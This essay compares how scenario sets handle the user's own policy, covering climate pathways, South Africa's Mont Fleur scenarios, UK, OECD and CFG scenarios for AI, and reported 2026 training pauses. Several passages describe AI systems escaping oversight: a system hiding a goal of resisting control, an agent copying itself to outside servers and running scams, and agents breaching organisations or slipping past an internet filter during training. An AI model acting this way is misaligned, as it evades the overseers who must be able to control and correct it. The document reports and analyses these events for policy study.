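| Medium | Keep the policies of 2025 and add no new ones | SSP2 |
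| Medium-to-Low | Strengthen their policies late and reach net zero carbon dioxide around 2100 | SSP2 |

The Medium scenario is the new baseline. It includes only policies that governments are carrying out, and excludes pledges and net-zero announcements that no policy supports. Van Vuuren and colleagues extend the existing policies beyond their announced periods so that later studies can measure the effect of new ones. The British government's AI scenarios similarly leave out new policy.

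A baseline fixed in 2025 is more realistic than one with no climate policy, but it will also become outdated. In the previous round, about five years passed between the first emissions data and the last climate-model runs. By then, the period from 2015 to 2020, which the runs were meant to project, was already in the past.

High explores how bad warming could plausibly become. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that it is neither business as usual nor the no-policy reference for the other scenarios, a change of role that Roger Pielke Jr., a critic of the earlier scenarios, also points out. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of modelling teams, warns that even with High's lower emissions, warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 because the climate's response is uncertain.

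Medium and Medium-to-Low are a better pair for testing climate policy than High and Medium, because they share a socioeconomic pathway and differ mainly in what governments do about the climate. High and Medium follow different pathways, and High could also include an end to the rapid fall in renewable energy costs, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of abandoning climate policy.

The seven scenarios therefore use policy to distinguish futures. This suits climate models, which need a wide range of emissions but not an explanation of who chose them. The United States and China, however, should treat a rollback of their own policies as an option to test, even though they don't fully control its causes, such as local opposition to wind farms or fears about jobs.

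### Three questions about South Africa

South Africa's planners had a different problem, because the main uncertainty was political. Nelson Mandela had left prison in February 1990, and the white minority government was negotiating with movements it had recently legalised, including his African National Congress (ANC). The first election open to all races did not take place until April 1994.

Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (2019) reprints the 1992 newspaper supplement in which the Mont Fleur team presented its work. Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, brought together 22 people for workshops at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Stellenbosch. They included Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni of the ANC, an economist from the rival Pan African Congress, trade unionists, academics and a senior manager from the Chamber of Mines. All took part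 as individuals. Adam Kahane, a scenario planner from Shell, ran the discussions.

The team began with 30 stories, including a revolution, a right-wing revolt and a free-market utopia. It checked whether each was plausible and consistent, kept nine, and then reduced these to four. The project held its press launch at Johannesburg's airport on 27 August 1992, as announced in the University of the Western Cape's *Future options for SA to go public* (1992).

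Three political questions, asked in order, produced the four outcomes.

| Scenario | Is there a settlement? | Is the transition rapid and decisive? | Are the new government's policies sustainable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | No | Not asked | Not asked |
| Lame Duck | Yes | No | Not asked |
| Icarus | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flight of the Flamingos | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Ostrich, negotiations fail and the government forms an alliance with moderates that the liberation movements reject. Resistance and repression damage the economy, and the parties probably resume negotiations later in a worse position. In Lame Duck, a coalition spends most of the decade under minority vetoes and sunset clauses, which keep parts of the old system in place for a time. Its decisions satisfy nobody, and investors wait to see who will govern next.

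In the Icarus scenario, a popular government takes power quickly and spends far more than the economy can support. Prices soar, the currency falls and the economy collapses. In Flight of the Flamingos, the government controls its spending and directs it towards social needs. Growth starts slowly but averages close to 5 percent a year.

Three yes-or-no questions could give 2³ = 8 combinations, but the set has only four scenarios because a "no" ends the sequence. The team could have written a scenario with a slow transition and sustainable policies, but it assumed that a long transition would cripple even an effective government, because investors would still fear what came afterwards. That assumption may have been right, but nobody could test it with these four scenarios.

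### What the scenarios changed

The strongest claims about the project's influence come from Kahane himself. In *Learning from Experience* (Kahane, 2010), he recalls that Manuel and Mboweni presented the scenarios to Mandela and other ANC leaders, who generally thought a new government could simply redistribute the country's wealth. Icarus contradicted this view, and the warning came from the party's own economists. When some of those present objected, Joe Slovo, chairperson of the South African Communist Party, argued they should take it seriously. Later ANC governments kept strict control of public spending, and Kahane credits the project with helping to avert an economic disaster.

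Two people who later ran South Africa's economic policy support part of this account. Manuel, by then finance minister, said in 2000 that Mont Fleur did not lead directly to the government's 1996 economic programme, although a fair amount of the programme came from the project. Mboweni promised bankers in 1999 that "We are not Icarus". Both men had helped write the scenarios, so their remarks are evidence that the ideas stayed with participants, but not of how much the project influenced anyone else's decisions.

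Another of Kahane's stories is weaker evidence for the scenarios themselves. Derek Keys, finance minister in the white minority government, attended a workshop and shared a briefing on the state of the economy. Manuel repeated it to Mandela, who was alarmed and decided to break the deadlock in the negotiations. The briefing described the actual economy rather than a scenario, and the workshop mattered because it gave Keys and Manuel a chance to talk.

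Kahane's introduction in the Global Business Network reprint is more modest, describing the project as one of dozens of forums that brought South Africans together in those years and saying that it did not resolve the crisis. Reos Partners' *Mont Fleur Scenarios* (2005), from the consultancy where Kahane later worked, reports that at least one unnamed political party reconsidered its approach to the constitutional talks because of the scenarios. Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, credits Flight of the Flamingos with foreseeing the careful spending and growth of the Mandela and Mbeki years, which is evidence of the team's good judgement but does not necessarily show that the scenarios had influence.

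### Scenarios written by people who can act

Kahane argues that ordinary scenarios help an organisation adapt to a world it cannot control, but that people who can influence the future together should also use scenarios to shape it. His method based on this idea became known as transformative scenario planning. Its first step, as he describes it in a later book, is to convene a team "from Across the Whole System". In Börjeson's typology, these scenarios would be strategic, with a normative element in the favoured ending.

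The argument is strong when no single party can choose the outcome. Neither the ANC nor the government could choose a settlement by itself, but together they largely could. Scenarios that left politics out would have offered them little. The Mont Fleur scenarios gave opponents shared names for the ways they could fail. F. W. de Klerk, the president, reportedly used one of these names when he heard about the project, saying "I am not an Ostrich." The participants also agreed that armed revolution, continued minority rule and a tightly restricted majority government could not work.

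But the team did not include everyone whose choices it described. Its list of participants includes no official of de Klerk's National Party, and there could be no settlement without that party. Global Business Network counts the omission of the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter in South African politics, as a failure of the project. The members could influence the answers to their three questions, and some later helped decide the third, but they could not decide the first among themselves.

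The Mont Fleur scenarios were also little help with detailed decisions. The team admitted that it could not say which compromises would make a settlement possible and which would lead to Lame Duck, or how much social spending the economy could bear before the country ended up in Icarus. The negotiators and the next finance minister had to decide these things. A government chooses a budget and finds out later whether the country can sustain it, so "Are the government's policies sustainable?" does not describe an option.

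The scenarios also paired the favoured policies with favourable external conditions. Flight of the Flamingos assumed access to world markets and a fairly stable region, although no foreign aid on the scale of the Marshall Plan. Ostrich began with foreign governments becoming more tolerant of white South Africa. A minister could not tell from the scenarios whether the Flamingos policies would survive a fall in the gold price or the closure of export markets. The team could have tested this by keeping its political questions and running the policies under two or three different world economies.

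The Mont Fleur scenarios steer readers towards one ending. Kahane calls them three futures to avoid and one to work towards, and even their names make the preference plain. He also insists on discussing what might happen separately from what people want and what they will do, and it is hard to see how a set with a single good ending respects that separation. The team steered readers this way to show a frightened country that a good outcome was possible. Members who disagreed about socialism and free markets could all support Flight of the Flamingos, partly because they left open where it would lead.

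The drawback is visible in a story that the Mont Fleur team left out, "The Chilean Option: Growth through Repression". An ANC member proposed it early in the project, and it started an important discussion but did not become one of the four scenarios. The published scenarios link repression to economic decline and democracy to growth. Le Roux wrote in the 1992 report that many recent economic successes abroad had happened under political suppression, and he cited Sweden and Malaysia as examples of success through compromise. The team may have had good reasons to think that repression would not bring growth in South Africa, but readers had no scenario in which to examine the possibility.

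## The UK government's AI 2030 scenarios: the user's own policy left out

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways AI could develop by 2030, so that departments can test their policies in each. The scenarios leave out anything the UK government itself might do, whereas the Mont Fleur team built its scenarios around choices that South African politicians could make. The office published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 as an update of *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which it wrote in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit and published in April 2025.

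The rule is hard to follow because Britain takes part in several of the developments the scenarios describe. For example, it helps negotiate international standards and runs hospitals that may or may not use AI.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

For the first set, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. It began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. Each became an axis between two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The office then used morphological analysis to remove the combinations that seemed especially implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and the experts voted to help choose the final five scenarios: Unpredictable Advanced AI, AI Disrupts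 the Workforce, AI "Wild West", Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, and AI Disappoints.

The 2026 update has six axes because it separates AI's effect on jobs from how widely AI is used. AI can be widely used without replacing many workers.

- Capability is how well the most advanced systems perform.
- Distribution and model access runs from a few companies and countries with closed, expensive systems to many competitors with affordable ones.
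- Security covers both whether AI systems behave as intended and how much harm malicious people do with them. A high score means less harm.
- Adoption is how widely people and businesses use AI and how much freedom they give it.
- Labour displacement runs from AI that mostly helps workers to AI that mostly replaces them.
- Global cooperation runs from rivalry and conflict to shared standards for governing AI.

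The Government Office for Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis. The scale covers only outcomes the office considers plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than in 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
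| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI causes less disruption than people expected. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download become nearly as good as the best closed ones, which helps both small businesses and criminals. AI can do most remote jobs in the next two scenarios. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise it and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms replace large numbers of workers and much of the profit goes abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything while the United States and China race each other, and the leading system hides its goal of resisting human control.

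### A rule that covers one government

The office called the first set "policy off". It left out new British policy so that officials could add their own ideas to each scenario and see how well those ideas worked. It acknowledged that the British government would in reality act before 2030.

This makes each scenario a policy-free baseline, but one that excludes less than the IPCC's 2000 baselines because it leaves out only the UK government's policy. Other governments can still act. In Take-Off, the US government brings the leading American companies into a partnership that controls access to the best systems, and China nationalises its AI sector. This suits scenarios written for the British government, which has to treat most US and Chinese actions as external.

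Suppose the Treasury wanted to test wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs. In Slow Burn, it would be cheap because AI displaces few people. In Transformation Economy, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. The insurance would do nothing for the rest, and the Treasury would have to pay for it while income tax revenue fell. In Take-Off, it would also do nothing for people who find no work, but the economy would be growing fast, so the Treasury might pay for it by taxing the owners of capital. The test suggests adding help for people who stay unemployed.

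The first set of scenarios also treats slowing AI down as a policy decision. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, a company releases a system so general that nobody can test it for every use. The Government Office for Science asks how anyone could pause the use of such a system once people depend on it. It also lists the pace of change among the trade-offs for policymakers.

A pause by American developers would be external to Britain, so the rule would allow it in a scenario. Yet neither slow scenario in the 2026 set involves a voluntary slowdown. Both result from shortages of computing power and data, the limits of current designs, or a conflict that disrupts supply chains. The cause matters for planning because a developer that stops voluntarily still has its chips and can restart quickly.

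### What Britain controls on each axis

Britain does not fully control any of the six axes. Capability is almost entirely external, and distribution is mostly external. Britain can influence the other four, each of which includes something Britain decides for itself.

| Axis | What Britain has to take as given | What it can influence | What it can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How fast American and Chinese developers advance | How much AI research takes place in Britain | How much public money to spend on that research |
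| Distribution and model access | How many companies compete at the frontier | Whether allies share their best systems | Which suppliers public bodies may use |
| Security | How hard it is to make AI behave as intended | How carefully developers test their systems | How to protect public services from AI-enabled attacks |
| Adoption | How reliable and cheap AI becomes | How quickly businesses and households use it | How far hospitals, schools and the armed forces rely on it |
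| Labour displacement | Which tasks AI can do more cheaply than people | Whether firms retrain workers or replace them | Taxes, benefits and employment law |
| Global cooperation | Whether the United States and China reach agreement | Whether allies adopt common standards | Whether Britain itself signs and complies |

Global cooperation is difficult to treat as external because Britain is one of the countries whose cooperation the axis measures. Britain hosted the 2023 summit, where 28 countries endorsed a declaration on managing AI risks together. The Government Office for Science reports that only Britain and the United States refused to sign the joint principles at the 2025 summit. Britain's signature might matter a good deal to an agreement among allies, though it could not end the rivalry between the United States and China. The axis would better separate external conditions from British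 policy if it measured cooperation among other countries and left Britain's participation as an option to test.

The adoption axis includes the question "how much autonomy will we grant it", where "we" covers households, companies and ministers. Ministers can decide whether AI may approve benefit claims, but not how many people ask a chatbot for medical advice. The first set of scenarios partly separated government decisions from everyone else's by rating public-sector use of frontier AI on its own. That rating was low or medium-low in all five scenarios. This made the assumption about public-sector use visible, but it was still a guess about what the scenarios' user would do.

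In the 2026 set, AI improves health care and other public services in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. The British state runs most of the country's health care, so in these scenarios public bodies must have bought the technology and allowed staff to use it. Hospitals might do some of this under existing rules, but if a health department used either scenario to test a plan to introduce AI, part of the plan's success would already be built into the scenario.

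The security score combines the technical problem of making AI systems act as intended, which Britain can do little about, with crime and attacks, which it can do more to prevent. The Transformation Economy scenario scores 4 because AI systems generally act as intended, although serious malicious incidents continue. A Home Office team working on fraud would need separate scores for the technical problem and for crime and attacks.

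Labour displacement, like the forcing level in the climate scenarios, is better understood as a result, because it depends on capability, adoption and what the government does. The Government Office for Science acknowledges this by listing government intervention among the factors that determine whether employment stays stable. Officials can therefore use the displacement scores as starting points for testing employment policy, but a successful policy should change them.

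### The scenario in which Britain must have acted

Augmented Growth is the only scenario with a new theme, and the office added it to balance the risks with opportunities. In it, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" establish shared safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so it must have helped to set the standards or agreed to them, even though the scenarios are supposed to contain no British intervention.

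The scenario also has international limits that require people to stay involved in most military uses of AI. If Britain observes them, it has restricted its own armed forces. That contradicts the rule, which the office says covers any policy intervention by the UK government, not only domestic policy.

This matters most to the diplomats who might use the scenario. A Foreign Office team that wanted to know whether Britain should join an agreement on AI safety would find that the scenario assumes it has already joined. The other four scenarios would not help, because none scores above 3 for cooperation. Augmented Growth also has the highest scores for both cooperation and security, and the office partly attributes both to earlier AI accidents and misuse, so a reader cannot tell how much of the safety comes from the standards.

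The office could fix this with a scenario in which the EU and the other allies agree on the standards while Britain is still undecided. Officials could then compare joining, staying out, and copying the rules without a treaty.

### What a passive government leaves out

In the Transformation Economy scenario, unemployment has reached recession levels by 2030, AI has become the decisive political issue, and there are large protests against it. The British government still introduces no new policy. Voters would hardly put up with that, and ministers would probably act long before then.

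The Government Office for Science acknowledges that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust led to significant government intervention, but it places such intervention outside the scope of the scenarios. It also assumes that, in the scenarios with higher adoption and displacement, no regulation, large redistribution of income or public backlash has prevented firms from using AI to replace workers.

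As a result, the set has no scenario in which AI is very capable but little used. The office says this could happen if access were restricted or if legal, regulatory and cultural barriers remained strong. Unpredictable Advanced AI, in the first set, came close, scoring 5 for capability and 2 for use. The update merged it into Take-Off, which scores 4 for adoption.

Leaving out the government's reaction can also make a new policy look better than it is. If ministers do not regulate in 2027, they will probably regulate in a hurry in 2029, after a scandal or a rise in unemployment. If officials compare early regulation only with permanent inaction, they credit it with benefits that late regulation might also have brought. They could correct this by testing a third option in each scenario, in which the government waits and then responds to public pressure.

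Treating the government as a single user creates another difficulty. The health department cannot set taxes or employment law, so much of the policy the scenarios leave out is external to it. The same is true of companies and local councils, which the first set suggested might find the scenarios helpful for planning. A firm deciding whether to replace its call centre with AI would have to add British regulation as another uncertainty before using the scenarios, because Parliament might restrict such systems.

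### Is the need for intervention a finding?

One key finding of the 2026 set is that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". This is reasonable as a statement about what is possible, because it needs only one plausible route to disaster. The office supports it with outside research on AI systems that deceive their operators and on cyberattacks that rely heavily on AI.

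The scenarios cannot show that government intervention would prevent the harm, though a reader could easily infer this. Laid out like the decision table for a pause, they would fill five columns but only one row, because Britain does nothing new in any of them. Even without new British action, three of the five score 4 or 5 for security, although Augmented Growth probably owes some of its score to the standards that Britain must have accepted.

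Take-Off fits the finding worst. Its danger arises while the American and Chinese governments are intervening heavily, and their race is a main reason developers neglect safety. By then, Britain has lost most of its influence. The scenario instead supports the warning that some kinds of government intervention could make a catastrophe more likely.

The first set was more circular. Most of the experts consulted by the Government Office for Science believed that good outcomes would require new policy, so the office left out scenarios that were largely favourable. It then reported, as a key finding, that most experts thought policymakers would need to act. This accurately reports expert opinion, but the scenarios add no independent support for it, because the office had used that same opinion to decide which futures to include.

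The office also recommended stronger international collaboration as a low-regret action, because it would help in every scenario. No scenario in the first set scored above 3 for cooperation, so the set contained no future in which countries already worked well together and more British diplomacy would have added little.

The case for leaving out British policy does not depend on these findings. Departments need a common starting point, and a department that wrote its own plans into the scenarios would probably assume they had worked. If officials published a scenario in which ministers introduce a new tax or ban, readers would be likely to take it for an announcement. The omission distorts the scenarios less for Britain than it would for a more powerful user. Britain has little control over how fast the frontier advances, whereas an American set that left out American policy would lose much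 of the story of Take-Off.

### How people have used the scenarios

The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used the first set of scenarios to stress-test policies, but it does not name any policy that failed a test or changed because of one. *AI Scenarios 2030* has one case study, from the Department of Health and Social Care, and the first set includes a detailed account of discussions with the public.

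For those discussions, the research company Thinks recruited 32 people in three places, each of whom attended two workshops. They considered four factors: safety, capability, use and constraints. In the scenarios, constraints were limits such as shortages of data and computer chips. The Government Office for Science added regulation and laws to the constraints for the workshops because participants could not otherwise have discussed them in that part of the exercise.

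The change let people talk about policy, but it also combined a choice with an external condition. Participants liked AI Disappoints best, and some called it ideal because it had high safety and high constraints. In that scenario, poor data and persistent errors are the main things holding AI back, and there is no new British law. The preference therefore doesn't show whether participants wanted regulation or were relieved that progress had slowed. They did call for regulation elsewhere. They also found risks easier to imagine than benefits, which the office attributed partly to its decision to write difficult scenarios.

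Officials can also use the scenarios for backcasting, which Global Government Forum describes as starting from a scenario that a team considers desirable. The team then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the 2026 set, the desirable scenario would probably be Augmented Growth, much of which depends on foreign companies and governments. The first set offered a safer method for policies with limited reach. Officials keep all five scenarios, rewrite only the parts that Britain can influence, and look for steps that would help in several of them.

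The Department of Health and Social Care used the 2026 framework to test its current strategies and look for actions that would work in several futures. It chose the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and extended them further into the future. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry about whether the scenarios were credible. The case study describes this process but doesn't report which strategies did well or badly.

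The department assumed highly capable AI throughout, because it thought the important question for health care was how Britain would use advanced AI. That left out the two scenarios in which progress slows. A hospital plan that relies on AI to cover a staff shortage is most at risk in those scenarios, because the technology might arrive late or need more supervision than expected.

It also redefined some of the axes in ways that reintroduced British choices. Security came to mean whether governance could manage risk without making the country less competitive, and global cooperation came to include whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it from abroad. The government can at least partly decide both. If one scenario assumes that Britain builds and another that it buys, the department cannot compare the two options under the same conditions.

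## Speed of AI progress as an axis: the OECD and CFG scenarios and the training pauses of 2026

Of the six axes in the British scenarios, capability is the one Britain controls least. The speed of progress, which determines how capable AI will be in any given year, is only partly an external uncertainty. Governments can't legislate for breakthroughs, but in two scenario sets written for governments that distinguish futures by speed, the speed depends partly on what governments and companies decide. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, also stopped parts of their own training.

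### Four trajectories with mixed causes

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four possible speeds of AI progress in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, which studies policy for its mostly wealthy member countries. They reviewed research, interviewed nine experts and extended past trends in the length of task that AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. The table shows the length of software task that the best systems would finish more than half the time.

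| Trajectory | Assumed trend in task length | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Reaches twice the 2025 level and stops | 4 hours | The speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer | 2 days | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | Doubles at the same rate as before | 24 days | Computer chips under Moore's law |
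| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10 percent faster | More than a month | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and the figure for Progress Stalls is already out of date. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

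The four trajectories have no probabilities. The experts mostly expected capabilities in the range of Progress Slows and Progress Continues, though all thought a wide range was plausible.

Most of the uncertainties behind the trajectories are technical. Models have improved predictably for years with greater size and more training data, but the gains may be shrinking. Training models to reason works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, and may not carry over to other work. Nobody knows whether developers can build systems that keep learning after release, stay on course through long tasks, solve unfamiliar problems or handle physical objects.

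Three more uncertainties concern what goes into AI development. The first is whether developers will have enough computing power and data, since electricity shortages could begin to hold them back around 2030. The second is whether algorithms will keep getting more efficient. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, but the easiest improvements may already have been made. The third is how much AI will speed up its own development. In one set of trials, AI assistants helped programmers complete tasks 26 percent faster, while in another trial they slowed experienced developers by about 20 percent.

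The last group of influences includes regulation, economic conditions, public opinion, the ownership of AI companies and rivalry between countries. Some are plainly decisions. For example, governments help decide how much electricity and water data centres can use, and in Chile concerns about water temporarily halted a data centre project.

Hobbs and colleagues treat such decisions as alternative causes of all four trajectories. They first give a mainly technical explanation for each trajectory, then add that investment, public attitudes or policy could have the same result. Policy might stall, slow, support or speed development, "deliberately or unintentionally". Progress Stalls therefore covers both a world in which larger models no longer work better and one in which governments have banned them. The difference might not matter to a hospital that buys AI software, as long as the software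 stays the same, but it would matter to a labour ministry, because a new government could lift a ban but not a technical limit.

The mixture is more awkward for a government that could impose the ban. Suppose the US government wants to test a limit on training under Progress Slows. The limit may change little if progress is slow for technical reasons, and it is already part of the scenario if the US government caused the slowdown. Hobbs and colleagues give one set of capabilities for both cases, so officials would have to separate the two themselves.

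Companies appear in the scenarios mostly as investors and builders. The possible causes listed for the slower trajectories include falling investment, but not developers halting their own training.

The trajectories do include another decision, how closely people supervise AI. In Progress Slows, people review its important actions, while in Progress Continues it often works independently within broad limits. The experts pointed out that the amount of human involvement is a design choice as well as a technical matter. Organisations using AI could still check most of its work even if it became as capable as in Progress Continues.

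### Five scenarios on two axes

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, added a second axis, concentration, in *The future of AI*. The speed axis runs from gradual progress, with AI settling into narrow uses, to rapid growth as AI automates AI research. The concentration axis runs from many competing developers to a single dominant one. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) narrate the five scenarios year by year and describe their positions on the axes as approximate.

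The last column of the table shows how fast the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows. The figures come from the Centre for Future Generations' (CFG) account of its method. CFG expects this growth to slow over time in every scenario.

| Scenario | What happens | Initial growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Larger models stop paying off, investment falls and smaller open models spread | 2.5 times |
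| Big AI | Capable agents still need supervision, and a few American companies dominate | 3 times |
| Diplomacy | An AI system escapes its developer's control, and governments start to coordinate | 3.25 times |
| Arms Race | The United States and China pour resources into secret defence projects | 3.25 times |
| Takeoff | AI automates its own development, and each improvement speeds up the next | 3.5 times |

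The two axes summarise scenarios that CFG built from a longer list of factors. Its researchers identified 25 that could change major decisions and kept nine that were fairly independent of one another. Each became a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether one developer leads the others by at least a year. The nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. Like the British team, CFG used morphological analysis to remove combinations that seemed inconsistent or implausible. It grouped the rest into about ten storylines, consulted 20 experts and ended with five scenarios. It chose not to assign them likelihoods.

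CFG also took the riskier step of removing combinations that seemed less relevant to policy. One was a future with powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, but no large-scale misuse. CFG removed it because it thought futures with misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it considered this one unlikely. Yet a government deciding whether to restrict open-weight models needs to consider this future, because it is the one in which a restriction has drawbacks and prevents little harm.

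Two of the nine questions are about what governments do. The first is whether the United States and China have both launched huge projects to win an AI race. The second is whether at least 20 countries or regions, "including the US, the EU, and China", have agreed to binding restrictions on developing the most powerful models. A "yes" to the second means that the EU has signed, so an EU official who treats the agreement as an external condition has the same problem as the British diplomats with Augmented Growth.

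Each scenario has two endings that share a history up to a branching point. Who controls the outcome at that point varies by scenario. In Plateau, a company bets on one enormous training run, and no government decides whether it succeeds. The run disappoints in the first ending. In the second, it succeeds, and a research collective later breaks the safeguards on a rival's open model.

In Big AI, the leading companies become indispensable in both endings, but in one they threaten to withdraw their services from places that regulate them. The EU responds by weakening its proposed data protection rules. An EU official can treat the threat as external, but giving in is the EU's own decision, and the scenario cannot show what would happen if the EU refused.

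CFG added some endings after its experts objected to the drafts. The first version of Arms Race assumed that competition would lead to open conflict. Reviewers suggested that rival powers might instead settle into a long, tense balance, so CFG wrote an ending for each outcome. Having both endings keeps readers from assuming that a fast race must end in war.

### One scenario from start to finish

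The Diplomacy scenario begins towards the fast end of the speed axis. Its training runs initially grow as quickly as those in Arms Race, and only those in Takeoff grow faster. Three American companies lead and Chinese companies compete with them, so no single developer dominates. The table follows the scenario to Licensed Utopia, the more hopeful of its two endings, and sorts each step for an EU policymaker.

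| Time | What happens | External to the EU | The EU's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | AI improves quickly while safety research lags | How fast American and Chinese companies advance | How much safety research to fund |
| 2027 | Britain proposes joint security research, but nobody makes a firm commitment | American reluctance | Its own preference for waiting |
| September 2027 | US officials approve the release of an AI agent called Nova | The approval | Whether and how Europeans may use Nova |
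| Late 2027 | Nova copies itself to outside servers and makes about $140,000, mainly from scams and theft | The incident | None |
| Soon afterwards | The US president calls on American companies to pause deployment | The call and the companies' response | None |
| Early 2028 | Governments agree to pool money for safety research | What other governments contribute | Whether to reserve 35 percent of the computing power in its new AI centres for safety and security |
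| 2029 | The United States and China restrict the release of more capable models but keep developing them | The agreement | None |
| 2029–2030 | Researchers learn to detect and correct deceptive AI | Most of the breakthrough | How far to support the European researchers who contribute |
| By late 2031 | The United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries sign a treaty to license advanced AI | Whether the others sign | Whether to sign |
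| 2032 | Treaty members raise the limit on capabilities | The other members' votes | How to vote |

The Diplomacy and Arms Race scenarios start at the same speed, so politics explains much of the difference between their paths. In Diplomacy, training compute grows much more slowly after the Nova incident. A president then asks for a pause, two governments restrict new releases, and a treaty limits what companies may develop.

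The other ending, Unstable Pause, has the same history until early 2029. Developers then adopt designs that hide the models' reasoning. Safety research falls behind, partly because the release restrictions keep European scientists from studying the newest systems. In 2031 a new US president allows limited use of advanced research agents, and China does the same within days.

The EU reserves computing power for safety research before the scenario splits into two endings, one a success and the other a failure. This is a small stress test of European policy under different conditions, although neither ending shows what would have happened without the reserved computing power.

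The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) tested policies more directly in a follow-up study, *AI Preparedness*. Evaluators rated more than forty options for Europe and kept twenty that did well across the five scenarios. One was a unified European capital market, which would make it easier to raise money for AI. CFG considers this critical in Big AI and Arms Race, where access to capital determines who can compete, and less urgent in Plateau.

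Another option was to create zones with faster permits for data centres. The Big AI scenario is a fair test of this policy because in it, slow permits and disputes between member states delay European data centres. A third option was a "CERN for AI", a shared research institution named after Europe's particle physics laboratory. The Diplomacy scenario is less suitable for testing this option because the EU has already created one there.

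### Developers stop some of their own training

The pauses of 2026 followed failures to control AI agents. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. The pause lasted two weeks and covered deployment-focused training of the latest models, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and an August Axios report. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

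Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) described a narrower pause. The company had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the settings in which models practise tasks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

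The widest pause came in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced a pause in other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models "with tool-use (defined broadly)". News reports described this as a halt to training the latest models, though OpenAI's wording may have allowed training without tools. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would restart when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave no date.

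Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Shelving a release does not by itself stop the company from developing a better model.

Technical problems contributed to these pauses, because the companies could not reliably contain their agents, but they could have continued training anyway. No shortage of chips, data or ideas forced them to stop. When CFG chose its parameters, it had considered a similar situation in which a company crosses one of its own safety thresholds without the required safeguards. CFG left this out of its nine main questions, partly because the company might find a way to continue.

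That doubt was reasonable. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A laboratory's decision to pause can thus depend on the speed of other laboratories, which is external to it.

### The argument over pacing

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps for controlling the pace of AI in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate their pace, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to let in outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer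 xAI, wrote that "Dario is right".

Anthropic could admit evaluators without anyone else's agreement, but it could not set the industry's pace by itself. Amodei's second and third steps depend on joint decisions by companies and governments.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. On 15 September, according to ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta was also choosing when to release AI, so the disagreement is over whether companies should make such choices separately or together.

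President Trump opposed slowing AI development as national policy. He said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. That day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, non-binding accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The United States had also just announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios.

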